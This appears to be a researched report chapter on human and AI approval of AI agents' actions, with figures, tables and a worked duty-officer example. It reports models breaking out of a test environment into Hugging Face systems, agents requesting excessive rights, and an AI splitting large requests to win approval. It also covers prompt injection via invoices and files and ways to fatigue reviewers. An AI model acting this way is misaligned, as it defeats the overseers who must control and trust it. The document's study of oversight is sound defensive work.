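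### Diluted responsibility in teams of AI agents

AI agents in teams can show a similar pattern. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that all ran on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

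In the teams, a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five or less with the remaining two.

The teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient data. When they discovered that it was missing patients, they were less likely to try to fix it, often because the fault was outside the part they had to write. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, these differences explained the gap less clearly.

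Adding approvers didn't reliably help. In some teams, a coder couldn't finish a piece of work until a reviewer agent approved it. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and a manager who reviewed everything, and they also told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these arrangements consistently closed the gap, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety.

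Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. In the sepsis task, it raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over ordinary teams. Adding a safety document written by the manager brought the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable remedy across models.

The agents were writing software, not ruling on permission requests, and all the models were Anthropic's. But the reviewers' role was much like a second approver's. The comparison suggests that giving one agent clear responsibility for the overall result can matter more than adding another approval step.

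### An AI model as the second approver

An AI model can add a great deal to a human approver who misses most bad requests. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the tester and the automated reviewer both missed 110 dangerous commands. About 100 would be expected if their misses were independent, so the misses overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. The testers alone caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, the reviewer alone caught 89.0%, and at least one of them caught 89.6%. The testers therefore added only 0.6 percentage points to the reviewer's catch rate, because even an independent approver contributes little if they rarely catch anything.

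However, the experimenters had inserted those commands themselves. When an AI agent makes a bad request because it has misunderstood something, an AI approver may misunderstand the same thing.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how often this happens by having 15 models judge the same true and false statements. Using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, they found that errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If a requester and an approver each accept 10% of false claims, and their errors are independent, the approver would accept 10% of the false claims that the requester believes. With a correlation of 0.36 it would accept 42% of them, and with 0.26 it would accept 33%. An approver with a good overall record can therefore be much worse at catching a particular requester's mistakes.

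Choosing an approver from a different model family made little difference to the number of shared errors. With one type of classifier, pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another type, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an accurate approver from the same family can be a better choice than a less accurate one from another. The models judged ready-made statements, and Gorbett and colleagues think errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has written.

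More capable models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models, and among those that shared a developer or a base architecture.

A second AI approver may repeat the first one's errors even if it is a different kind of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well general language models and specialized decision models grade against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with more effort. Some of these errors may reflect unwritten conventions among the human graders rather than faulty reasoning by the models, but an AI approver could miss an organization's unwritten rules in the same way.

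A second approver may add more by seeing different evidence than by being a different model. If a defender AI mistakes a scheduled backup for an intruder copying files, a second model that reads only the defender's summary will probably agree, even if a different company made it. A weaker model with access to the backup schedule could catch the mistake. But if an intruder has planted misleading text in the logs, an approver that reads the same logs may be misled too.

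## Ways to keep an approval from becoming automatic

An organization can try to keep its approvers attentive by sending them fewer requests, giving them better information, testing them, or changing what they gain and risk when they approve. The evidence for these remedies is uneven, and some are still proposals.

| Remedy | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sending fewer requests | A simulation, and one small experiment that found no benefit | Nobody sees the dangerous actions that the filter lets through |
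| Describing effects instead of commands | An experiment with 80 people | Approvers take about twice as long |
| Hiding the requester's argument | Tests on an AI reviewer, not on people | The reviewer loses some useful context |
| Planting test requests | Routine use at airports, but only a proposal for reviewers at AI companies | Reviewers work under surveillance |
| Requiring written reasons | A comparison of alert levels at one hospital | Delay, and reasons that mean nothing |
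| Choosing approvers who don't gain from approval | Only a proposal for AI agents | The approver may know less about the work |
| Auditing a random sample | Only a proposal for AI agents | A lot of work, and the results come late |

### Sending fewer requests

Sending a reviewer more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows this in a simulation of a coding agent, a software guard and a human reviewer. The guard gives each of the agent's actions a risk score. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the others wait for the reviewer.

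The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they have done *C* reviews, which is their capacity. After that, their catch rate falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%:

catch rate after *n* reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is down to 50% after 50 reviews and to 20% after 65. Lowering the guard's threshold therefore lets fewer dangerous actions run without review, but it also tires the reviewer, who then misses more of the ones they see.

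| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best shares are high because Turan used 125 mostly difficult actions, of which 83 needed approval or blocking. In ordinary work, dangerous actions are much rarer. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the guard sends the reviewer 20 actions that include eight of the dangerous ones. A reviewer who catches 80% of those eight stops about six. If the reviewer sees all 1,000 actions and catches 10% of the dangerous ones, they stop one.

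Filtering can help even if the guard misses most of the dangerous actions. If the guard sends the reviewer a share *s* of the dangerous actions, filtering catches more of them whenever *s* times the rested reviewer's catch rate exceeds the tired reviewer's catch rate. With these numbers, *s* must exceed 12.5%, so a guard that sent on two of the ten dangerous actions would be enough.

The 80% figure is optimistic. Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts. At those rates, the reviewer who sees 20 actions would stop one or two dangerous ones, and the reviewer who sees all 1,000 would probably stop none. Filtering would still help, but most of the dangerous actions would go ahead with or without it. In Yan's study, people who decided on ten requests did no better than those who decided on 18.

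Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that nobody has fitted the curve to real people. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers with rest.

If reviewers do tire like this, an attacker can exploit it by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, the reviewer has a capacity of 25. If the guard sends the reviewer 88% of routine actions, an attack with 50 harmless actions succeeds 40% of the time. If the guard sends only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. With 250, it succeeds about 80% of the time under either guard.

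It can be hard for a filter to tell which actions can safely skip review. On Turan's examples, the guard could catch every dangerous action only by also sending the reviewer nearly all the safe ones. Another way to cut requests is to limit the damage the agent can do by putting it in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can work freely but can't affect anything outside. The documentation for OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who get too many mundane requests to adjust the sandbox's boundary first, for example by letting the agent write to a scratch folder.

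*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes having a separate AI agent, instead of the user, approve actions that would cross the boundary. With this change, OpenAI's coding agent stops for human approval about 200 times less often. This solves human fatigue, but safety now depends on how well the second agent judges the actions.

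### Describing effects instead of commands

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

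In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that a prompt should describe the combined effect of an action and the steps before it. From their prompt, the user would learn that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice data and was about to send it to the auditor. To test the idea, they asked 80 volunteers to decide on 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

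| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The catch rate rose from 45% with the first prompt to 76% with the last. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing those facts around the effect cut unsafe approvals by another eight percentage points, but this could be chance, since the plausible range runs from 20 points fewer to four points more. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where volunteers approved seven of 30 requests with either prompt.

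The volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than most approvers do, since half of the requests were unsafe, and 12 decisions are too few to cause much fatigue. The better prompts also took longer. Someone who gets 100 prompts a day would spend about 28 more minutes on the last kind than on the first, and might well stop reading them, so this remedy probably works best after the organization has cut the number of requests.

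A description of the effect also has to be correct. Hossain and colleagues generate their descriptions from a record of what the agent did, not from the agent's own account. In a separate test without volunteers, their software detected 89% of 120 rule violations, so an approver would have had no warning about the rest.

Systems can also limit the harm by undoing commands. In experiments with coding agents in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the system rolls back a command that the approver blocks and tells the agent why. This works for changes to files, but not for an email that its recipient has already read.

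### Hiding the requester's argument

A requester's explanation can help an approver understand a request, but it can also persuade them to approve a bad one. In Claude Code's auto mode, the approver is an AI model that sees the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from it because they might convince it that the user had already agreed to something. Anthropic also hides the files and web pages the agent has read, which can contain an attacker's instructions.

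When Anthropic let the reviewer see the agent's messages and the material the agent had read, the reviewer missed more real cases of overreach. The company suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. The published result covers both additions together, so it doesn't show how much harm the agent's messages did by themselves. When Anthropic hid the user's messages along with the other two, the reviewer missed even fewer cases but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

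Some actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, skip the reviewer. The others get a fast check that errs toward blocking. If that check flags an action, the model reviews the action again and reasons through the case before deciding.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 cases) | Real overreach missed (52 cases) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
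| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes nearly all the false alarms but also clears some dangerous actions that the first had flagged. With only 52 cases of real overreach, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Hiding the agent's arguments from the reviewer doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, because the misleading evidence comes from the user.

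An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found far more misses. It used deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's goal was clear but not, for example, how much the agent could change to achieve it. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far and blocked 20% of the acceptable ones. Many of the misses were file edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't check, but the reviewer also missed 70% of the excessive actions it did check. Anthropic's 17% comes from a different mix of cases, so both figures could be right, but the reviewer is clearly much weaker when the user's instructions are vague.

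An approver can get more facts without relying on the requester's argument. In 2026 Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the automated reviewer with artificial examples of harmful actions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The reviewer then missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. It could now tell whether the agent was sending code to the team's private repository or publishing it, without using the agent's description.

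People may also be vulnerable to a requester's arguments. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time. This figure alone doesn't show how often they would have chosen it without the promotion. Hiding explanations from human approvers could backfire, since many of them can't work out what a command does without an explanation.

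In auto mode, the user has to approve actions manually after the reviewer blocks three in a row or 20 in a session. The reviewer is supposed to refuse some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks for them. Like mandatory drug alerts, this prevents careless approvals but allows no exceptions, so a user who still wants the action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

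### Planting test requests

Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of real bags. Real threats are rare, so screeners would otherwise get little feedback on whether they can spot them. The images also make targets more common, which should help because people miss more targets when they are rare. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the images. At many airports, EU rules bar screeners who score too low from working until they retrain and pass a test.

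Planted test requests can measure an officer's catch rate, the share of bad requests the officer refuses, because the organization knows which requests are bad. Suppose a company adds 20 bad requests to the 1,000 real ones an officer handles in a month, and the officer refuses 12 of the 20. The officer caught 60% of them, but with only 20 tests the true catch rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%. The company can't work out the catch rate from the approval rate for the real requests, because nobody knows how many of those were bad. It should also check how many sound requests the officer refuses, since someone who refused everything would catch all 20 bad ones.

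The tests are only useful if they look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's test images, and about a third looked unrealistic. A gun might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would put it. The problem affected 65% of the images of loose items in trays, but only 8% of those of bags. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws can score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

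An organization also has to analyze its test results. Otherwise, it can run tests for years without learning which threats its staff tend to miss. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, recommended that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) collect complete data on its X-ray operators' tests and analyze them nationally. According to GAO (2016), the TSA agreed.

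Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research propose similar tests for AI companies. A company would plant flaws in its AI agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and count how many got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. It would also plant flawed proposals for major decisions reserved for people, such as whether to release a model, and count how many the decision-makers rejected.

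AI companies have let outsiders test their automated monitors in this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who handle what those monitors flag. The closest precedent is Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, but it measured how people respond to permission prompts during coding, not how well a company's safety staff review flagged activity. Anthropic's safety staff review about 50 records of agent activity a week, out of roughly 100,000 that the monitors flag.

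Planted tests have drawbacks for the reviewers who take them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest that a missed test could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining, but warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the scores to judge performance. Reviewers would then have a reason to look for signs of a test instead of danger. Reviewers who suspect a test may also pay more attention than usual, in which case the results would overstate the reviewers' usual catch rate.

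A test with planted requests also measures only the kinds of defect its designers thought of. If all the planted requests contain a visible mistake, the result doesn't show whether the approver would notice an omission. Planting a warrant application would be awkward because an officer would have to swear to invented facts. Courts would find it easier to audit real applications afterwards.

### Incentives and written reasons

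Many approvers benefit from saying yes. A developer who approves a coding agent's command finishes their work sooner, and a judge who approves a warrant avoids an argument with the police. Mitchell and colleagues propose choosing overseers who don't benefit from approval, dropping productivity targets that penalize careful review, giving overseers breaks, and rotating people between tasks. These ideas are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them on people who supervise AI agents.

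Separating the approver from those who benefit from a request also has a drawback. The person who benefits often understands the request best, so an outsider may need more time or rely more heavily on the requester's explanation. An outsider who has to meet a quota of approvals per hour would also be under pressure to say yes, even with no stake in the outcome.

Requiring a written reason can make approval less automatic because it adds work. At the Shanghai hospital, doctors abandoned a much larger share of flagged prescriptions when they had to write a reason for keeping them than when they only saw a reminder, though other differences may explain part of the gap. The requirement probably helps only if someone might read the reason, which was rarely the case in the Norwegian hospitals.

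A judge in Utah has to explain a refusal, which makes approval the easier choice. Requiring approvers to name the evidence that convinced them would put some of that burden on approvals. Mitchell and colleagues go further and suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. The recommendation then can't influence their first judgment, and an auditor can later see whether they changed their mind.

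### Auditing a random sample

Auditors can estimate an officer's catch rate, the share of bad requests the officer refuses, by re-examining old decisions, without planting fake requests. Suppose an officer approves 970 of 1,000 requests and refuses 30. Auditors check 200 randomly chosen approvals and find two that the officer should have refused, which suggests about ten among all 970. They also check the 30 refusals and find that 15 were right. The officer therefore caught about 15 of 25 bad requests, or 60%.

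The auditors examined 230 cases, but this estimate depends on just two mistakes, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. When bad requests are rare, planted tests give more information for the same amount of work. But audits show what real bad requests look like, which could help a company design more realistic tests.

This calculation works only if the sample is random, which the Inspector General's sample of 29 FISA applications was not. Random selection also deters careless requests, because requesters can't predict which files the auditors will open.

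Auditors could review each case twice, first seeing only what the approver saw and then the whole file. If the problem is visible in the first review, the approver missed it. If it appears only in the whole file, the approver needed better information, and telling them to read more carefully wouldn't help.

Mitchell and colleagues' proposals include audits of past decisions. Whether approvers become more careful when they expect an audit is an open question.

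### Why the Dutch review board refuses more

In the Netherlands, the intelligence services need a minister's approval to use intrusive powers such as hacking. A review board called the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB) then rules on whether that approval was lawful. Two of its three members have long experience in the courts, and the third is a technical expert. Except in emergencies, the services can't start until the board agrees.

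In 2025, the Dutch TIB refused 206 of 4,615 requests, or 4.5%. Britain has a similar two-step system, but its commissioners refused only 0.15% of warrants in 2024.

Part of the gap probably comes from how the two countries count refusals. The Dutch services amended and resubmitted nearly 70% of the refused requests, often to target fewer people, and the board then approved them. In Britain, a commissioner might have asked a question and approved the revised version without recording a refusal. Only 60 of the Dutch refusals, or 1.3% of all requests, were final, which is still more than eight times the British rate.

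The Dutch board may also apply a stricter test than the British commissioners do. It checks whether each use of a power is necessary, proportionate, well targeted and the least intrusive option, and whether the request meets the formal requirements. More than half of the refusals in 2025 were at least partly about proportionality. Security Management's *Toename inzet bijzondere bevoegdheden door inlichtingendiensten* reports that proportionality was also the usual reason in 2024. The British commissioners review the minister's conclusions as a court reviews a government decision, which may leave the minister more discretion.

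But a high refusal rate can also result from bad requests. The Dutch rate rose from 3.6% in 2024 to 4.5% in 2025, and the board attributes part of the increase to carelessness. More than a quarter of the refusals for the civilian service, the AIVD, and about 15% of those for the military service, the MIVD, were for avoidable mistakes such as missing information. The board links these mistakes partly to the AIVD's decision to do less internal legal checking.

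The services also made requests that the board was unlikely to approve. They often wanted to spy on people or companies that they didn't consider a threat but that might have information about someone who was. The board allows this in some circumstances, but less often than the services would like. Some refusals therefore reflect a continuing disagreement about when such spying should be allowed, whereas American government lawyers seem to avoid filing FISA applications they expect to lose.

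Fatigue doesn't seem to have lowered the refusal rate. Requests rose by more than 30% in 2024, and TIB (2025) states that the board worked as carefully as before. That assurance is weak evidence, but the refusal rate went up when requests rose again in 2025. The board also has more time per request than a judge on warrant duty. With the equivalent of about 15 full-time positions, it has roughly five working hours per request, including management and office work.

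The board also has information that many approvers lack. Permission usually lasts three months, and a renewal request generally has to describe what the surveillance has produced. The board has noticed that intercepting internet cables yields little useful information for the amount of data collected, and it considers this when deciding on renewals.

In one case, this kind of knowledge helped the board catch an omission. The MIVD asked to hack a target without describing the specific technical risks. The board knew of such risks from its own work, and it refused the request because neither it nor the minister could judge proportionality without a description of them.

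Refusing a request has taken the board more work since July 2024, when a temporary law let ministers appeal some of its rulings. The board now has to address every legal point, even undisputed ones, in any refusal that a minister can appeal, and it says that this work and the appeals take up a lot of its small staff's time. The one appeal in 2025 succeeded because the board had relied on incorrect facts. Appeals can therefore correct mistaken refusals, but they also give the board a reason to approve doubtful requests.

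## Would human sign-off restrain a defensive AI system?

Suppose a defensive AI system asks the duty officer for administrator rights on a thousand machines for four hours, but the logs show the intruder on only forty of them. Human sign-off restrains the AI if the officer notices the difference and narrows the request while the attack is still going on, and if the AI has no other way to get the rights.

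The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, described a case in July where a barrier of this kind failed. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. To get the solution to the test, the models exploited an unknown flaw in software at OpenAI, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards that normally restrict such behavior, so the case doesn't show what a deployed model would do. But an approval requirement won't restrain a model that can bypass the software enforcing it.

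### What the AI asks for

An AI can ask for too much without trying to mislead anyone. Anthropic reports that one of its agents, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated reviewer compared the role with the task and blocked the request. A duty officer could make the same comparison if the request listed the machines that show signs of the intruder next to the machines the AI asks to control.

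How the company measures success can also encourage large requests. If it rewards its defender AI for removing intruders quickly, extra permissions help the AI and carry no penalty. Cybersecurity agencies from five countries give a similar example in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026): an agent told to maximize a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.

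The AI may also learn what officers approve. If they keep refusing requests for a thousand machines and approving requests for forty, the AI could send 25 requests for forty machines each. It could do this within one night if it remembers its earlier requests. A company that trains the AI on officers' decisions would reward whatever gets approved. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces weak oversight.

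Government lawyers also learn what the FISC accepts, which mostly improves their applications. A defender AI might likewise learn to include more evidence, or it might learn that officers approve short requests near the end of a shift. Either lesson would raise the approval rate. It is unclear whether a real defender AI would learn the officer's habits instead of the company's standard, but a limit on the total number of machines per night would at least stop it from splitting up a large request.

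### What the officer can check

The defender AI writes the summary of the evidence, so the officer needs to check it against the original logs. That helps only if neither the AI nor the intruder can change the logs. The five-country guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it.

In one of the guidance's invented scenarios, a malicious employee asks an update agent to install a security patch on every device and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. An officer who saw only "install security patch on all devices" would probably have approved the request.

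An intruder could also get permissions through the defender AI by planting instructions in a file that the AI reads. The AI may then request the rights the intruder wants. The request would come from the real system through the normal channel, so checking who sent it wouldn't reveal the attack.

Intruders can target the officer too. The Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire approvers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. An intruder might set off fifty false alarms before the real attack. By then the officer could be as inattentive as the testers who had answered fifty prompts in Anthropic's experiment.

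### Minutes to decide

The officer is less free to take time than a judge reviewing an ordinary search warrant. In October 2026, many organizations faced this kind of time pressure at once. The developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws on October 21, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models.

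Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

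A defender AI at one of these organizations would have had a good argument for wide permissions on October 21. If an officer had spent a day checking the request, the site might have been left open to attack, but immediate approval might have let a faulty change take it down. The organizations could avoid both risks by limiting access, which inconvenienced visitors but was reversible and gave the organizations time.

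The duty officer could do something similar by letting the AI disconnect the forty machines together, then taking twenty minutes to consider the request for administrator rights. This wouldn't work if the intruder had already spread further or if the forty machines ran a hospital's intensive care unit. But the officer can sometimes approve part of a request instead of granting or refusing all of it.

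The PHP case doesn't show how dangerous a delay would have been. Defenders may have prevented a mass attack by acting quickly, or attackers may have been slower than people feared.

### The costs of refusing and approving

An officer who worries about blame has a reason to approve the AI's request. If the officer refuses and the intruder encrypts the company's files, everyone will know by morning, but if the officer approves and the AI leaves behind an account with lasting administrator rights, the company may not notice for months.

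This asymmetry doesn't apply to every kind of harm. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre points out that defenders work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption they are trying to prevent. He therefore thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Chismon adds that if the company's systems went down, some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defense, except that they "can't shout at an attacker over the phone". An officer who has caused an outage before may be too reluctant to approve defensive actions.

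Even a conscientious officer should approve most requests if dangerous ones are rare. Let *q* be the chance that a request is dangerous, *H* the harm from approving a dangerous request and *D* the harm from refusing a sound one. Refusing is better when:

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*D*

If one request in 200 is dangerous and the officer has no further information, refusal makes sense only if *H* is more than 199 times *D*. If the officer then finds a warning sign that is 20 times as common in dangerous requests as in sound ones, the odds that the request is dangerous rise from 1:199 to about 1:10, and refusal makes sense once *H* is more than about ten times *D*.

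The officer's review is therefore useful only if it can find signs like this. Narrowing a request is often better than refusing it, because narrowing reduces *H* and may cause little delay.

### If nobody answers, and after the rights expire

The company also has to decide what happens to a request if the officer is asleep. If unanswered requests went through after 30 seconds, as they did at the Shanghai hospital, an intruder could get around human approval by attacking while the officer slept. The five-country guidance recommends that agents stop and escalate when uncertain, and never change their own privileges.

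That rules out giving the AI unrestricted break-glass access. The company could still approve some emergency measures in advance, such as disconnecting up to fifty office computers, and leave all other decisions to a person.

The administrator rights expire after four hours, but the accounts, passwords and programs that the AI created with them may remain. Someone has to compare what the AI did with what it said it would do, and undo anything beyond that. Bengio and colleagues describe proposals to group an agent's actions so that operators can reverse them as a unit. This would help with a changed firewall rule, but it would not restore a wiped server that has no backup.

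The five-country guidance also advises checking permission before each privileged action instead of once at the start. Otherwise, an intruder who later takes over the AI can use the officer's original approval.

### Comparison with police, judges and clinicians

The duty officer is in much the same position as a judge who reads a one-sided affidavit or a doctor who sees mostly harmless alerts. But a defender AI differs from a police officer in ways that affect how well approval works.

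| | Police officer asking a judge | Clinician overriding an alert | Defender AI asking a duty officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone else check the evidence before the decision? | Rarely | Usually nobody does | Often, if the logs are intact |
| Does the requester risk punishment for misleading others? | Yes | Yes | No, but the company can remove its permissions |
| Do mistakes repeat? | They vary between officers | They vary between clinicians | Every copy of the AI may make the same one |
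| Can the organization rehearse the decision? | Only to a limited extent | In simulations | Thousands of times |
| Can someone reverse a bad decision? | A court can exclude evidence but can't undo the search | Not after the patient takes the drug | Only partly |

A police officer who lies in an affidavit can go to prison, but no comparable penalty would deter an AI. Its engineers and the company that sells it have reputations and contracts to lose, so the pressure to make honest requests has to come through them.

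Repeated mistakes are a bigger problem with an AI than with police officers, but they are also easier to correct everywhere at once. If the defender AI always mistakes a certain kind of backup for theft, it will mislead officers at every company that uses it. Once one company finds the mistake, however, the developer can correct every copy.

### A year of requests

The following example assumes that a defender AI makes 200 elevation requests a week, one of them dangerous. That is 10,400 a year, 52 of them dangerous. No company has published such figures, and the catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment on coding commands, so the results show only what would happen if those rates also applied to elevation requests.

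| Who reviews the requests | Catch rate | Dangerous requests that pass in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A person, at the testers' average rate | 13.6% | 45 of 52 |
| A person, at the testers' rate after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 49 of 52 |
| Anthropic's automated reviewer | 89% | 6 of 52 |

The automated reviewer does far better, but it would still almost certainly approve at least one dangerous request. If it catches 89% of them, the chance of stopping all 52 is about 0.2%. To have an even chance of a year without a miss, the company would need a reviewer that catches 98.7%. The company therefore has to limit the damage an approved request can do, as well as trying to refuse the dangerous ones.

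Wrong refusals matter too. If a person refused 3% of the 10,348 sound requests, the AI would be denied permissions it needed about 310 times a year. If the automated reviewer blocked 0.4%, as it did with ordinary actions at Anthropic, the total would be about 41. Requests made during an attack are less ordinary, so the reviewer could block a larger share of them.

Now suppose the company approves small, reversible requests in advance and sends only the four largest each week to a person. Assume that 40 of the year's 52 dangerous requests reach that person and the other 12 go through automatically.

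| Officer's catch rate for large requests | Large dangerous requests that pass | Small dangerous requests that pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 35 | 12 | 47 |
| 17% | 33 | 12 | 45 |
| 60% | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| 90% | 4 | 12 | 16 |

If the officer reads no more carefully than before, the number of dangerous requests that pass rises slightly, from 45 to 47. The officer has to catch about 18% of the dangerous large requests to match the result of reviewing every request and catching 13.6% of the dangerous ones. The testers caught about 17% early in their sessions, so a rested officer who behaved like them would gain almost nothing by this measure. If the officer caught 60%, as people did when they reviewed every action in Yan's study, 28 dangerous requests would pass instead of 45.

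Counting requests understates the benefit, though, because the 12 small ones should do much less harm. If each affects one computer and the company can undo it, the result depends mostly on how well the officer handles the 40 large ones. With four requests a week, the officer can spend ten minutes on each and finish in 40 minutes, while 200 requests would take more than 33 hours at the same pace.

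The company could also combine the two methods by having an automated reviewer check everything before an officer sees the large requests that remain. If their catch rates were 89% and 60% and their errors were independent, about three dangerous requests would pass each year. More would pass if the same misleading log entries fooled both.

### Why approval might be only a formality

In this example, a company whose tired officer reviews everything stops three of 52 dangerous requests, but it can tell its board, customers and regulators that a human approves every use of administrator rights. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, has criticized this kind of reassurance in government. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 40 policies and concluded that people can't do the oversight the policies expect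 of them. The policies therefore legitimize flawed algorithms, because an agency can point to the human overseer instead of fixing the algorithm or deciding not to use it.

By this argument, requiring sign-off for the defender AI's actions could make the company less safe. A board that would never give an AI permanent control of a thousand machines might accept an AI that asks permission first. If the officer approves nearly everything, the board has accepted most of the risk it meant to avoid. When something goes wrong, the company can also blame the officer who clicked "approve".

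Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it. His survey concerns government decisions, often about individual people. A security officer with access to the logs may do better than an official who sees only a recommendation, but the company would have to demonstrate this. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that US policymakers are similarly assuming that human oversight works as human review becomes their default safeguard.

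Automation may also make the officer worse at the job over time. Mitchell and colleagues cite psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that operators lose skill and awareness as a machine takes over more of their work, so they are least prepared when they most need to intervene. If the defender AI handles every routine intrusion, the officer may have little practice in judging what a serious one requires. Sending the officer fewer requests reduces fatigue but could make this problem worse.

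### How approval could work

Companies can prepare for large elevation requests, while judges can't do the same for individual warrants. Before any attack, the security team can list the emergencies it expects and decide which rights each would justify. If a password is stolen, for example, the defender AI might be allowed to reset passwords on affected machines but not to delete files. During an attack, the officer would only have to compare the request with the plan and look closely at any differences. Regular drills could also keep the officer's skills from fading.

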